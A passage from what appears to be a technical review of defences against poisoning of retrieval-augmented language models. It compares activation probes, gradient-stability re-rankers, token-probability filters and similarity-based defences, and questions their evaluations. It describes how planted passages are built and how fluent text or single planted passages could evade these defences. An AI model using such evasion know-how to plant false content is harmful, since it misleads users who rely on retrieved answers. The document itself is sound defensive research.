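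A probe could also learn features of PoisonedRAG's passages that are unrelated to deception, such as their length. Kumar and Sahaym measured the passages' lengths with the target question included, as the attack's code inserts them. On Natural Questions, 90% of the planted passages had between 31 and 41 words, while the middle 90% of clean passages ranged from 8 to 195. A single clean passage can easily fall in the narrower range, but five in the same context rarely would. A classifier that receives the whole set could use this difference if the summary vectors encode length.

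Repeated wording is another likely clue, since a passage that contains the question word for word may be easy to detect from the summary vector. Moradi and colleagues attacked 2,000 questions per dataset, far more than the 100 in the original PoisonedRAG tests, so they presumably generated most of their planted passages themselves. How to interpret the results depends heavily on whether those passages also contain the question.

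This problem is common. In Kumar and Sahaym's review of 21 evaluations, eight verifiably used planted passages that contained the target question, and five used planted passages with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. One of those five tested a defence based on the generator's attention, another internal signal. Its planted passages had 119 to 162 words and its clean ones had exactly 100, so word count alone separated them with a score of 0.999 out of 1.

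Moradi and colleagues also tested CEG-RAG with three re-rankers and describe it as robust to the choice. A company could therefore keep its existing re-ranker and train a probe for it. But the probes could still be relying on a shortcut. If the planted passages share an obvious feature, all three cross-encoders may register it.

A better test would remove the repeated question, match the lengths of planted and clean passages, and include an attack that the probe wasn't trained on. It should also report results at the threshold the system would use. When planted passages were as long as clean ones, Kumar and Sahaym's medical scorer missed about 99% of them at its original threshold. It still ranked planted text above clean text fairly well (0.953, where 0.5 is guessing), and with a new threshold set to allow 5% false positives, it missed only 32.1%.

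CEG-RAG could be vulnerable to the same problem because it only repairs a context after flagging it. If a change in the planted text pushes every context below the threshold, CEG-RAG repairs nothing, even if the probe still gives planted passages the highest scores. Using those scores to demote passages without a threshold would avoid this but would disturb some clean rankings.

### Reading the generator's activations

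A probe can also be trained on the generator's activations. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) gives the generator the question and the retrieved passages, then records its activations at the last input token, across all layers. The probe is a neural network that turns these activations into a vector. Training moves the vectors of correct responses closer together and further from those of responses that follow the attacker. To classify a new response, RevPRAG finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

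The main test covered five generators, from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to a version of Llama 2 (13 billion). Each dataset had 3,000 questions, half of them attacked. Of these questions, 70% were used for training, 20% for testing and 10% for the labelled examples. RevPRAG detected 97.0% to 99.9% of the poisoned responses, with false positive rates of 0.1% to 7.0%.

These rates can't be compared directly with CEG-RAG's. RevPRAG counts a response as poisoned only if the generator gave the attacker's answer, and as clean only if it gave the correct one. It leaves out responses that mixed the two answers, refused to answer or made some other mistake, and these are probably the hardest to classify. The generator may also have been easier to probe because its poisoned and correct responses differed in form. With GPT2-XL on Natural Questions, poisoned responses averaged 7 words and correct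 ones averaged 12.

RevPRAG's tests were broader than CEG-RAG's in some ways. On HotpotQA, Tan and colleagues varied the number of planted passages from one to five, and detection stayed between 96.3% and 99.5% for the three generators they tried. It was also above 96% for each of three attacks: PoisonedRAG, Zhong and colleagues' retrieval attack, and GARAG, which makes small changes, such as typos, to existing documents. But they don't report training the probe on some attacks and testing it on another. They propose collecting new training data when new attacks appear.

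Another experiment added spelling and grammar mistakes to half of the clean texts. Detection stayed at about 97% to 99%, with false positive rates of at most 3.4%. The probe therefore doesn't seem to depend on clean text being tidier than planted text. Other clues could still help it, and Kumar and Sahaym could not determine whether RevPRAG's planted passages contained the target question.

A comparison with an ordinary text classifier casts further doubt on how much the activations add. Tan and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, as a detector of false passages. The table shows results with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) as the generator.

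| Dataset | RoBERTa: detected / false positives | RevPRAG: detected / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97.7% / 6.3% | 98.6% / 0.9% |
| HotpotQA | 95.6% / 1.8% | 97.3% / 1.7% |
| MS MARCO | 94.6% / 7.0% | 97.8% / 1.1% |

RevPRAG did better than the text classifier on every dataset, and its lower false positive rates on two of them would matter in practice. But the classifier found nearly as many attacks without access to the generator, so most of these planted passages must have been recognisable from their text. The test gives little evidence about passages that aren't. The same comparison would be useful for CEG-RAG, with a text classifier trained on exactly the same passages as the probe.

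The choice between the two probes also depends on which model the defender can inspect. RevPRAG needs the generator's activations, which a company can't get if it uses a closed model through an API. CEG-RAG needs only the re-ranker's, and the re-ranker is often a small public model that the company runs itself. CEG-RAG also acts before the generator writes anything and tries to supply a better context, whereas RevPRAG only flags the response, so another system has to repair it.

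The generator's activations may be harder for an attacker to disguise. *Through the Stealth Lens* argues that a few planted passages can control an answer only if they influence the generator more than the honest passages do, which should leave a detectable trace. The argument is weaker when planted passages fill the context, because then no single passage needs unusual influence.

It doesn't apply to a re-ranker, because a planted page only has to look relevant to the cross-encoder, as the manual's page does, and its effect on the answer comes later. An attacker could therefore try to make the page's summary vector resemble those of genuine passages while keeping the false claim that misleads the generator. *Through the Stealth Lens* notes that existing attacks weren't designed to be stealthy. Tan and colleagues didn't test their probe against an attack designed to evade it, and Moradi and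 colleagues' abstract doesn't report such a test either.

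## Does an unstable score give a planted passage away?

The detectors and probes described so far learn from examples of planted text, so they may learn quirks of those examples. A stability test doesn't need examples. It makes many small changes to the passage or the model and checks whether the relevance score stays about the same. If an attacker has tuned a string of tokens to one retriever, removing a few of those tokens may break the match. A genuine page about pump warranties should match the question in several ways, so its score should depend less on any few tokens.

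Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, built a re-ranker on this idea and report that it cut the success of three attacks to almost zero. (They are a different group from the Yin and colleagues who tested prompt injection.) But the spreads in their results suggest that some of the rates come from only ten answers. All three attacks also used optimised tokens, the kind of text most likely to have an unstable score.

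### Disturbing the retriever

ProGRank uses the retriever itself to reorder the candidates, so it needs no second model and no training. If the defender can't inspect the deployed retriever, they can use another one in its place.

ProGRank runs the retriever 20 times on each pair of question and passage, with small random disturbances. Token dropout hides each token of the passage with a probability of 10%. Encoder dropout randomly switches off some of the model's internal values, as happens during training. The main results combine the two.

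The PoisonedRAG passages in the test each contained 30 optimised tokens. If each token has a 10% chance of disappearing, all 30 remain in only about 4% of runs.

The simplest test would measure how much the score moves between runs. ProGRank looks at the score's gradient, which lists how fast the score would change if someone adjusted each of the model's parameters a little. Calculating this for every parameter would take too long, so ProGRank uses only one LayerNorm, a small layer that rescales the values passing through the network:

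$$g_r = \nabla_{\vartheta}\, s(q, p_r)$$

Here $p_r$ is the passage as disturbed in run $r$, $s$ is the retriever's score, and $\vartheta$ are the parameters of that layer. Yin and colleagues call these vectors probe gradients, but unlike the probes in the previous section, they involve no trained classifier.

The 20 gradients should be nearly the same if the match depends on the same features in every run, but should differ in direction or length if the match depends on a string that some runs break.

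### From gradients to a new score

ProGRank measures the disagreement in two ways. Let $\bar g$ be the average of the $R$ gradients. Leaving out the tiny constants that prevent division by zero, the consistency and its penalty are

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\lVert \bar g \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} \lVert g_r \rVert^2}}, \qquad P_{\mathrm{rep}} = -\log \mathrm{Rep}$$

Consistency is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they cancel out.

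The dispersion penalty starts with a stability score for each run, which falls as that run's gradient moves away from the average:

$$c_r = \exp\!\left(-4\,\frac{\lVert g_r - \bar g \rVert}{\lVert \bar g \rVert}\right)$$

ProGRank takes the 10th percentile of these scores as the passage's stability, $c$. A few bad runs are therefore enough to make a passage look unstable. The penalty grows quickly as $c$ falls, but a cap keeps it below 6:

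$$\hat P = \frac{-\log c}{c}, \qquad P_{\mathrm{dr}} = \frac{6\,\hat P}{\hat P + 6}$$

A gate then decides how much of the penalties to apply. Its centre, $\mu$, is a high score within the pool, roughly the eighth highest if there are 55 candidates. The gate and the final score are

$$w = \sigma(s - \mu), \qquad \tilde s = s - w\,(P_{\mathrm{dr}} + P_{\mathrm{rep}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as before, which gives 0.5 for an input of 0.

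The table works through two invented passages with a gate centre of 0.60.

| | Manual's page | Planted page |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, $s$ | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Consistency, Rep | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Stability, $c$ | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Dispersion penalty | 0.11 | 1.13 |
| Gate, $w$ | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Final score | 0.61 | −0.09 |

The planted page starts ahead of the manual and finishes far behind it.

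### When the penalties outweigh relevance

Yin and colleagues designed the gate to concentrate the correction on high-scoring passages, since low-scoring ones wouldn't reach the generator. But the retriever's scores are cosine similarities, which range only from −1 to 1. A passage with a score of 0.30, far below the centre of 0.60, still gets a gate value of 0.43. Even the largest possible gap, a score of −1 with a centre of 1, would give 0.12. In practice the gate stays close to one half, so ProGRank subtracts about half of the penalties from every candidate.

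The penalties can also be much larger than the differences in relevance. Suppose a legitimate parts list matches the warranty question mainly because it contains the pump's model number. It might have a score of 0.75, a consistency of 0.70 and a stability of 0.60, for a final score of 0.16. A barely related page with a score of 0.30 and gradients as steady as the manual's would get a final score of 0.23 and rank above the parts list.

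Real penalties are probably larger than the ones in this example, because the two measures of disagreement are closely linked. The average squared length of the gradients equals the squared length of their average plus the average squared deviation from it. The typical (root-mean-square) relative deviation is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\mathrm{Rep}^2} - 1}$$

For a consistency of 0.95 this is 0.33. If every run deviated by that amount, the stability would be 0.27, well below the 0.90 in the table. The manual's page would then end with a score of −0.74 and the planted page with −2.77. The order would be the same, but the original scores of 0.70 and 0.82 would hardly matter.

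Two of the paper's results are consistent with this. Removing the dispersion penalty hurt performance more than removing the consistency penalty, which can be much smaller. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, ProGRank reduced the hit rate at 50 to about 30%. Each pool had exactly 50 clean passages plus the planted ones, so in about 70% of cases every planted passage ranked below every clean one, including clean passages barely relevant to the question. This is very good separation, but it also means that instability counted for more than relevance.

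### Four defences on the same attacks

Yin and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each of HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, with 50 clean passages per question. They tested three attacks: the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and LIAR-RAG. The last two tune text to both the retriever and the generator. The generator received the top five passages. Unless they say otherwise, the results are averages over three retrievers and three 7- or 8-billion-parameter generators.

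They compared ProGRank with three defences:

- GRADA, from the paper by Zheng and colleagues, compares passages with each other.
- GMTP looks for improbable words among those that drive a passage's score.
- RAGuard is the system from Kumar and colleagues, whose adversarially trained retriever an earlier section described. Its second layer is also a kind of stability test. It removes one passage at a time, has the generator answer again, and measures how much the answer and the generator's uncertainty change.

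The first number in each table cell is the share of outputs that contained the attacker's answer and not the correct one. The second is the share that a language model judged to support the attacker's answer.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | GRADA | GMTP | RAGuard | ProGRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | 94.0% / 96.0% | 8.0% / 8.0% | 9.0% / 3.0% | 35.0% / 36.0% | 3.2% / 0.0% |
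| HotpotQA, LIAR-RAG | 73.9% / 82.6% | 0.0% / 4.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 34.8% / 34.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| HotpotQA, Joint-GCG | 96.6% / 94.9% | 8.5% / 11.9% | 10.2% / 3.4% | 44.1% / 43.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | 61.2% / 65.3% | 3.1% / 6.1% | 2.0% / 9.2% | 27.6% / 29.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Natural Questions, LIAR-RAG | 52.2% / 69.6% | 2.2% / 4.3% | 0.0% / 8.7% | 26.1% / 27.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
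| Natural Questions, Joint-GCG | 90.0% / 92.0% | 3.0% / 6.0% | 2.0% / 10.0% | 37.0% / 36.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG | 89.0% / 94.0% | 10.0% / 3.0% | 13.0% / 6.0% | 38.0% / 39.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| MS MARCO, LIAR-RAG | 58.7% / 80.4% | 6.5% / 2.2% | 8.7% / 8.7% | 34.8% / 35.5% | 1.1% / 0.0% |
| MS MARCO, Joint-GCG | 92.0% / 93.0% | 10.0% / 3.0% | 13.0% / 6.0% | 40.0% / 41.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

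ProGRank has the lowest attack success rate, or ties for it, in every row. The rates for GRADA and GMTP are close to ProGRank's, and either would have stopped most of these attacks. The paper also reports low success rates for attacks prepared with knowledge of ProGRank.

RAGuard's results are surprisingly poor, since Kumar and colleagues reported that its second layer reduced attack success to zero. But both the attacks and the set-up were different. In this comparison, RAGuard removed only one passage per question, so it could not have removed all five that PoisonedRAG planted.

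The judge was Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to screen for harmful content. Grading factual answers is a different task, and the paper doesn't check the judge's labels against human ones. The two measures mostly agree, though, so the choice of judge probably doesn't change the overall results.

ProGRank didn't always give the highest share of correct answers. On Natural Questions, the share under attack averaged 38.2% with ProGRank and 56.7% with GRADA. The generators were instructed to say "I don't know" if they couldn't find the answer, so some of the outputs that weren't correct may be refusals.

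### What a reported zero can show

Yin and colleagues print a spread beside each rate, such as 0.940 ± 0.239. If a rate $\hat p$ comes from $n$ yes-or-no outcomes, the usual formula for the spread (the sample standard deviation) is

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}$$

A reader can therefore roughly estimate $n$ from the rate and the spread. The table gives these estimates for four of the reported results.

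| Result | Reported | Spread if $n = 10$ | Spread if $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, attack success, HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | 0.940 ± 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| No defence, attack success, MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG | 0.890 ± 0.314 | 0.330 | 0.314 |
| ProGRank, correct answers, HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | 0.300 ± 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.461 |
| ProGRank, correct answers, MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG | 0.400 ± 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.492 |

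Five of ProGRank's nine accuracy results are exactly what a test with ten outcomes could give. The results without a defense fit a test with 98 to 100 outcomes in five rows and 23 to 59 in the other four. According to the paper, 20 of the 100 questions were used to choose ProGRank's settings and the other 80 for the comparison, which fits neither ten outcomes nor a hundred.

The attack success rates also appear inconsistent. For LIAR-RAG on MS MARCO, the paper gives ProGRank's string-match rate as 0.011 ± 0.316. One success in ten would produce that spread, but the rate would then be 0.100. The paper gives an average of 0.033 for MS MARCO, although the three rates in the table average only 0.004. A LIAR-RAG rate of 0.100 would make the average 0.033. Some of the printed numbers may therefore come from different runs.

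This is still an inference, because averaging over several generators and retrievers could change the spreads, and three of ProGRank's other accuracy results don't match any count of yes-or-no outcomes. But if the zeros also come from ten answers each, they are much weaker evidence than they look.

The paper reports these results as 0.000 ± 0.000, as if there were no uncertainty. The standard formula gives an error bar of zero whenever every outcome is the same, however few outcomes there are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns about this and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28% for zero successes in ten, and from 0% to 3.7% for zero in a hundred.

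The judged success rate without a defence was at least 65% in every row, so a single result of zero out of ten would show that ProGRank stops most of these attacks. But it couldn't show that ProGRank is better than GRADA or GMTP, whose judged rates were all 12% or lower.

Nine zeros together are stronger evidence. If they represented 90 independent answers, the upper limit would be about 4%, which is below the average judged rates for GRADA (5.4%) and GMTP (6.1%). But all three attacks may well have been tested on the same ten questions per dataset, which would leave only 30 separate questions and raise the limit to about 11%. ProGRank may be the best of the four on these attacks, but the published figures aren't enough to establish that.

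### Improbable words that drive the score

GMTP, short for gradient-based masked token probability, uses gradients differently. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) observe that optimised tokens raise the retriever's score and usually make little sense in context. GMTP looks for tokens with both properties.

It first measures how strongly the retriever's score depends on each token $t$, using the gradient with respect to that token's vector $e_t$:

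$$g_t = \lVert \nabla_{e_t}\, \mathrm{sim}(q, p) \rVert$$

GMTP keeps the tokens with the highest values above the passage's average, up to ten. It hides each of these in turn and has BERT estimate the probability of the original token from the surrounding text. The average of the five lowest probabilities is the passage's P-score. BERT would have a fair chance of recovering "warranty" in "The pump has a two-year warranty", but almost no chance of recovering a token from a meaningless string.

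GMTP removes any passage whose P-score falls below a threshold:

$$\tau = \lambda \times \text{average P-score of relevant passages}$$

Kim and colleagues calculated the average from 1,000 questions and their relevant passages, and set $\lambda$ to 0.1. On Natural Questions with the retriever from Karpukhin and colleagues, the average was 0.225, so the threshold was about 0.02. PoisonedRAG's passages averaged a P-score of about 0.0002, far below the threshold.

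With the same retriever, GMTP lowered the success rate of white-box PoisonedRAG from 80.0% to 3.5% on Natural Questions, from 89.5% to 7.5% on HotpotQA and from 72.5% to 4.5% on MS MARCO. It wrongly removed between 2.3% and 5.1% of clean passages across three attacks. GMTP replaces removed passages with other retrieved ones, which limits the harm from these errors.

However, a much simpler filter did equally well against PoisonedRAG. Removing every passage with a perplexity above 200 caught at least 99.6% of the attack's planted passages. White-box PoisonedRAG is therefore an easy test, and it is one of the three attacks in the ProGRank comparison.

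GMTP's advantage was clearer against AdvDecoding, which chooses tokens partly for how natural they sound. With the same retriever, the perplexity filter removed only 21% to 62% of AdvDecoding's passages, while GMTP removed all of them. Perplexity depends on all the words in a passage, so a long natural stretch can hide a few odd ones. GMTP considers only the words that matter most to the score.

GMTP may have been at a disadvantage in the ProGRank comparison. Yin and colleagues list $\lambda$ as 1.0, ten times the default. If their version used $\lambda$ in the same way, GMTP would have removed every passage with a P-score below the average for relevant text. Kim and colleagues warn that this threshold filters out too many relevant documents. Such over-filtering could explain why GMTP gave correct answers only 17% to 28% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 38% to 45% for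 ProGRank.

### Fluent text without optimised tokens

Both defences depend on traces that token optimisation leaves in a passage. Kim and colleagues varied the number of optimised tokens in each PoisonedRAG passage. With ten, GMTP removed at least 99.8% of the planted passages that the retriever returned, and with five it removed at least 96.3%. With only one, it removed 50.4% on Natural Questions, 57.1% on MS MARCO and 70.2% on HotpotQA. This weakness is predictable, because a single improbable token makes up only one-fifth of the P-score.

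Using fewer optimised tokens also meant that fewer planted passages were retrieved. On Natural Questions, 678 of the 1,000 planted passages reached the top ten with ten optimised tokens, and 282 with one. But those 282 probably ranked that high mostly because their ordinary text was already about the question.

Suppose the attacker doesn't optimise anything and writes a clear, fluent page that gives the pump's warranty as five years. This page and the manual's page both match the question through the pump's name, the word "warranty", a period in years and the general subject. If a run hides one of these words, the others remain, so ProGRank should give both pages similar penalties. The planted page could have the steadier score if it keeps to the question while the manual's page covers several subjects.

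GMTP should have the same problem. In a text about warranties, BERT would assign a high probability to the words that contribute most to the planted page's score. Hiding "five" wouldn't help much either, because BERT shouldn't rate "two" as much more likely.

Neither paper tests this case. Kim and colleagues say they haven't tried GMTP on naturally written false information and that it may struggle there. In their review of defence evaluations, Kumar and Sahaym list optimised tokens as the feature that sets GMTP's planted passages apart. Yin and colleagues say that ProGRank targets attacks whose high scores depend on fragile features, and that they don't assume all planted text is unstable. The near-zero rates in their table are therefore weak evidence about black-box PoisonedRAG, which needs no optimised tokens.

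Fluent text isn't always stable, though. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) tested a related defence, RAGMask, which hides a few tokens at a time. It deletes the tokens whose absence sharply lowers the retriever's score, then re-ranks the passages by the remaining text. One attack inserted the user's question into randomly chosen, irrelevant documents. On Natural Questions, these documents had an average perplexity of 119, lower than the 143 for clean text, so a perplexity filter could not detect them. RAGMask still reduced the share of questions for which the retriever returned a planted document.

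It could do so because the inserted question was the only part of the document that matched. A stability test looks for a match that depends on a few words, and unnatural wording is only one sign of such a match. The false warranty page matches throughout, so there is no small part to remove.

Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a document that names Berlin as the capital of France. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can stop such a document, because retrievers capture only similarity of meaning. That is probably right for a test that scores each passage by itself. But the pool may also contain a page that names Paris, and a re-ranker that compares the two could at least detect the contradiction.

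## Can passages be judged by comparing them with each other?

A re-ranker can also score a passage by how closely it resembles the rest of the pool. If nine pages about the pump are similar and one is different, the different one might be planted. But if an attacker plants five pages that all give the warranty as five years, the planted pages are the ones that resemble each other.

Published defences treat similarity between passages in opposite ways. GRADA promotes passages that resemble many others, while GuardRAG removes the group of relevant passages that are most similar to each other. Each works well in the situation it was designed for, which is one planted passage for GRADA and several for GuardRAG.

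Both methods measure how similar passages are, not whether they agree on facts. If two pages differed only in that one said "two years" and the other said "five years", their vectors would be very similar, so neither method would detect the contradiction.

### GRADA: support from other passages

Zheng and colleagues built GRADA on the idea that attackers make a planted passage resemble the question but not the other passages. GRADA treats the pool as a graph that links every pair of passages, and weights each link by the pair's similarity, measured with either vectors or BM25. A BM25 score depends on which passage serves as the query, so GRADA averages the two scores.

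GRADA then uses a version of PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. All $n$ passages start with the same score. In each round, every passage shares its score among the others in proportion to the link weights:

$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{1-d}{n} + d \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} w_{jk}}\, s_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between passages $i$ and $j$, and $d$ is 0.85. The first term adds a small fixed amount to every passage's score. When the scores stop changing, the five highest-scoring of the ten passages go to the generator.

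If $d$ were 1, the final scores would be proportional to each passage's total link weight. At 0.85 the order is usually very similar, so GRADA roughly ranks passages by their total similarity to the rest of the pool.

Zheng and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.82 between honest passages and 0.35 between planted and honest ones. The table applies these figures to a pool with three honest passages, using an assumed similarity of 0.90 between planted passages.

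| Planted passages in the pool | Total link weight of each honest passage | Total link weight of each planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 2.85 |

A single planted passage ranks well below the honest ones, but three planted passages support each other enough to outrank them.

The strongest version of GRADA also subtracts a penalty for similarity to the question:

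$$w_{ij} = \max\{\mathrm{sim}(p_i, p_j) - \alpha\,[\mathrm{sim}(p_i, q) + \mathrm{sim}(p_j, q)],\; 0\}$$

Zheng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4. Suppose the manual's page has a similarity of 0.7 to both a dealer's page and a planted page, and the similarities to the question are 0.6 for the manual's page, 0.5 for the dealer's page and 0.9 for the planted page. The manual's link to the dealer's page then has a weight of 0.26, while its link to the planted page has a weight of only 0.10.

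#### Results with one planted passage

The table shows results with GPT-3.5 and black-box PoisonedRAG. The first number is the attack success rate with one planted passage, and the second is the accuracy with nothing planted.

| Dataset | No defence | GRADA, vectors | GRADA, BM25 | GRADA, BM25 and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.7% / 58.6% | 26.1% / 61.0% | 13.5% / 64.7% | 3.0% / 62.0% |
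| HotpotQA | 59.0% / 64.3% | 48.6% / 64.0% | 45.0% / 57.3% | 10.0% / 50.0% |
| MS MARCO | 46.5% / 76.0% | 29.0% / 74.3% | 16.5% / 75.0% | 8.5% / 75.3% |

With the penalty, the planted passage stayed in the context for 13% of the questions from Natural Questions and 19% of those from the other two datasets. BGE-reranker left it there at least 98% of the time on all three, so the modest protection it gave in this experiment must have come mostly from the order of the passages or from better honest passages.

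Some of the penalty's benefit may come from the giveaway Kumar and Sahaym found, since PoisonedRAG's black-box passages repeat the target question. A planted passage that answers the question without repeating it would probably get a smaller penalty.

The pages needed to answer a HotpotQA question may have little in common, so GRADA can demote one of them. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the generator, the penalised version lowered clean accuracy from 60.0% to 32.0% on HotpotQA and from 66.7% to 54.7% on Natural Questions.

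### GuardRAG: suspicion of tight groups

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite observation, that passages planted for the same question tend to resemble each other closely. It doubles the pool from five passages to ten so that more genuine passages are available. When two passages have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, it treats them as near-duplicates and keeps only the higher-ranked one.

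Next, GuardRAG groups the remaining passages. It finds the distance from each passage's vector to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and looks for the largest gap between consecutive values. The midpoint of that gap becomes the threshold for joining groups. In one example, five planted passages had nearest neighbours at distances of 0.32 to 0.36, and the other five had theirs at 0.61 or more. The threshold was therefore 0.49, and the planted passages formed one group while the others stayed separate. If the threshold would exceed 0.702, it does no grouping.

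Each group of three or more passages gets a suspicion score:

$$S = \frac{r \cdot \log(m+1)}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is the similarity between the question and the group's centre, $m$ is the number of passages, and $\sigma$ is their average distance from the centre. The paper adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to prevent division by zero. The table shows two invented groups.

| Group | Passages | Similarity to the question | Spread | Suspicion score |
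|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 7.6 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 3.4 |

GuardRAG removes group A and passes the rest to the generator. Most of the difference in score comes from the spread. If group A were as loose as group B, its score would be only 4.4.

GuardRAG scores groups only relative to each other and has no minimum score for removal. If group B were the only group of three or more, GuardRAG would remove it. A clean pool therefore loses passages whenever a group of that size forms.

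#### Results with five planted passages

Jiao and colleagues tested 900 cases across three attacks and three datasets. The planted passages were closer to each other than to clean ones in 896 cases, and fell into a single group in 862. For black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the average distance was 0.38 between planted passages and 0.68 between clean ones.

The next table gives results with five planted passages per question, averaged over six generators. The first number is the attack success rate, and the second is the share of clean passages that GuardRAG removed. The PoisonCraft attack adds optimised tokens to a fixed template.

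| Attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 4.0% / 3.0% | 0.8% / 6.0% | 8.0% / 10.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 6.0% / 1.0% | 5.7% / 2.0% | 16.2% / 8.0% |
| PoisonCraft | 2.2% / 0.0% | 4.5% / 0.0% | 2.7% / 1.0% |

Without a defence, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 77% to 87% of the time with Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and 23% to 40% of the time with GPT-4o, so these are large reductions.

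Another test, with three planted passages on HotpotQA, separates the effect of grouping from that of the wider pool. Grouping within the original five passages lowered attack success from 76% to 8%, but accuracy reached only 60%. With ten passages, attack success was 3% and accuracy was 86%. The wider pool therefore helped mainly by giving the generator honest passages to use once the planted ones were removed.

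Jiao and colleagues also tested GuardRAG on five planted passages split into a set of three and a set of two with different content. GuardRAG still removed 99% of them, and the attack succeeded 6% of the time. Since GuardRAG removes only one group, it must nearly always have put the two sets in the same group, so this was a weak test of divided attacks. In a harder test, the attacker used feedback from the defence to choose five passages that were less alike. GuardRAG then removed 72% of them, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time.

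### RAGDefender: estimating how many are planted

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which also treats close resemblance between passages as suspicious. (This is not the Kim who built GMTP with colleagues.) For questions that one passage can answer, RAGDefender divides the pool into two clusters and uses the number of passages that share the pool's main keywords to decide whether the smaller or the larger cluster is planted. It uses that cluster's size as its estimate of how many passages to remove, and removes the ones that appear most often among the most similar pairs.

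The estimate lets RAGDefender handle pools in which most passages are planted. On Natural Questions, with four planted passages for every clean one and GPT-4o as the generator, it held three attacks to a success rate of 3%. But RAGDefender always divides the pool into two non-empty clusters, so it removes at least one passage even when none are planted.

### When only one passage is planted

GRADA's main results all come from this situation. Zheng and colleagues argued that if an attacker planted several near-copies, a clustering step could merge them into one.

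Their explanation for GRADA's success may not hold on every dataset, though, because it requires a planted passage to resemble clean passages less than clean passages resemble each other. Jiao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but not on MS MARCO, where black-box PoisonedRAG's passages were on average closer to clean passages (0.60) than clean passages were to each other (0.68). This may be one reason the vector version of GRADA left the planted passage in the context for 69% of MS MARCO questions.

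GuardRAG ignores groups of fewer than three passages, so it can't treat a lone planted passage as a suspicious group. It could even help the attacker by removing genuine passages. Suppose the manual, a dealer's page and a support page all describe the two-year warranty in similar words, and a single planted page gives five years in a different style. The three genuine pages could form the only eligible group, and GuardRAG would remove them and leave the planted page. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak when few planted passages are retrieved.

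Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured this gap with a similar defence called CoordGuard. (They are not the Li and colleagues who timed LLM re-rankers.) CoordGuard links passages that resemble both each other and the question, then removes the highest-scoring linked group, which can be as small as two passages. The researchers kept the question and clean evidence the same and varied only the number of planted passages in a five-passage context. The table shows the attack success rates on Natural Questions.

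| Planted passages in the context | No defence | CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

CoordGuard more than halved the success rate of a single planted passage even though it looks for groups, probably because the planted passage often formed a group with honest ones. In the paper's main test, CoordGuard removed about half of the context on average. Removing half at random would have cut the success rate from 48.4% to about 25%, so CoordGuard's result for a single planted passage is only slightly better than chance.

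Without a defense, planting one passage instead of three lowered the attack's success rate by less than 10 percentage points, so an attacker who knows that a system looks for groups of passages has little reason to plant a group.

### When several passages are planted

GRADA becomes less useful as planted passages support each other more. When five of the ten passages in the pool were planted, the vector version did little better than no defence. The penalised version lowered attack success by 27%, but it kept out only 38% of the planted passages, while choosing five of the ten at random would have kept out half of them on average. The benefit probably came from adding five honest passages to the pool, not from the ranking.

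Li and colleagues also tested two defences that reward agreement, using up to three planted passages that supported the same false answer in different words. SeCon-RAG, which keeps the more self-consistent of two clusters, let the attack succeed 40.7% of the time, because that cluster was often the planted one. The attack succeeded 24.5% of the time against GRADA and 15.3% against CoordGuard, the lowest rate. The version of GRADA they tested could only add relevance to a passage's score, not subtract it as the penalty does, so the test didn't include GRADA's strongest version. Defences that vote over separate answers have a problem similar to SeCon-RAG's when planted passages form the largest group.

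Planted passages aren't always retrieved together. The main CoordGuard experiment added three planted passages directly to a list of candidates, and all three reached the top five for 52.9% of questions. When the passages had to be retrieved from the whole collection, all three reached the top five for only 19.9% of questions, while at least one did for 76.6%. About three-quarters of the affected contexts therefore contained just one or two planted passages. The groups would probably be larger for GuardRAG, which uses the top ten, but its tests with five planted passages are still a favourable case.

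### When honest passages agree

Clean pools often contain several passages that describe the same fact. GRADA ranks these passages higher, which may explain why it slightly improved GPT-3.5's clean accuracy on Natural Questions. GRADA does worse when the needed passage has little in common with the others, as on HotpotQA.

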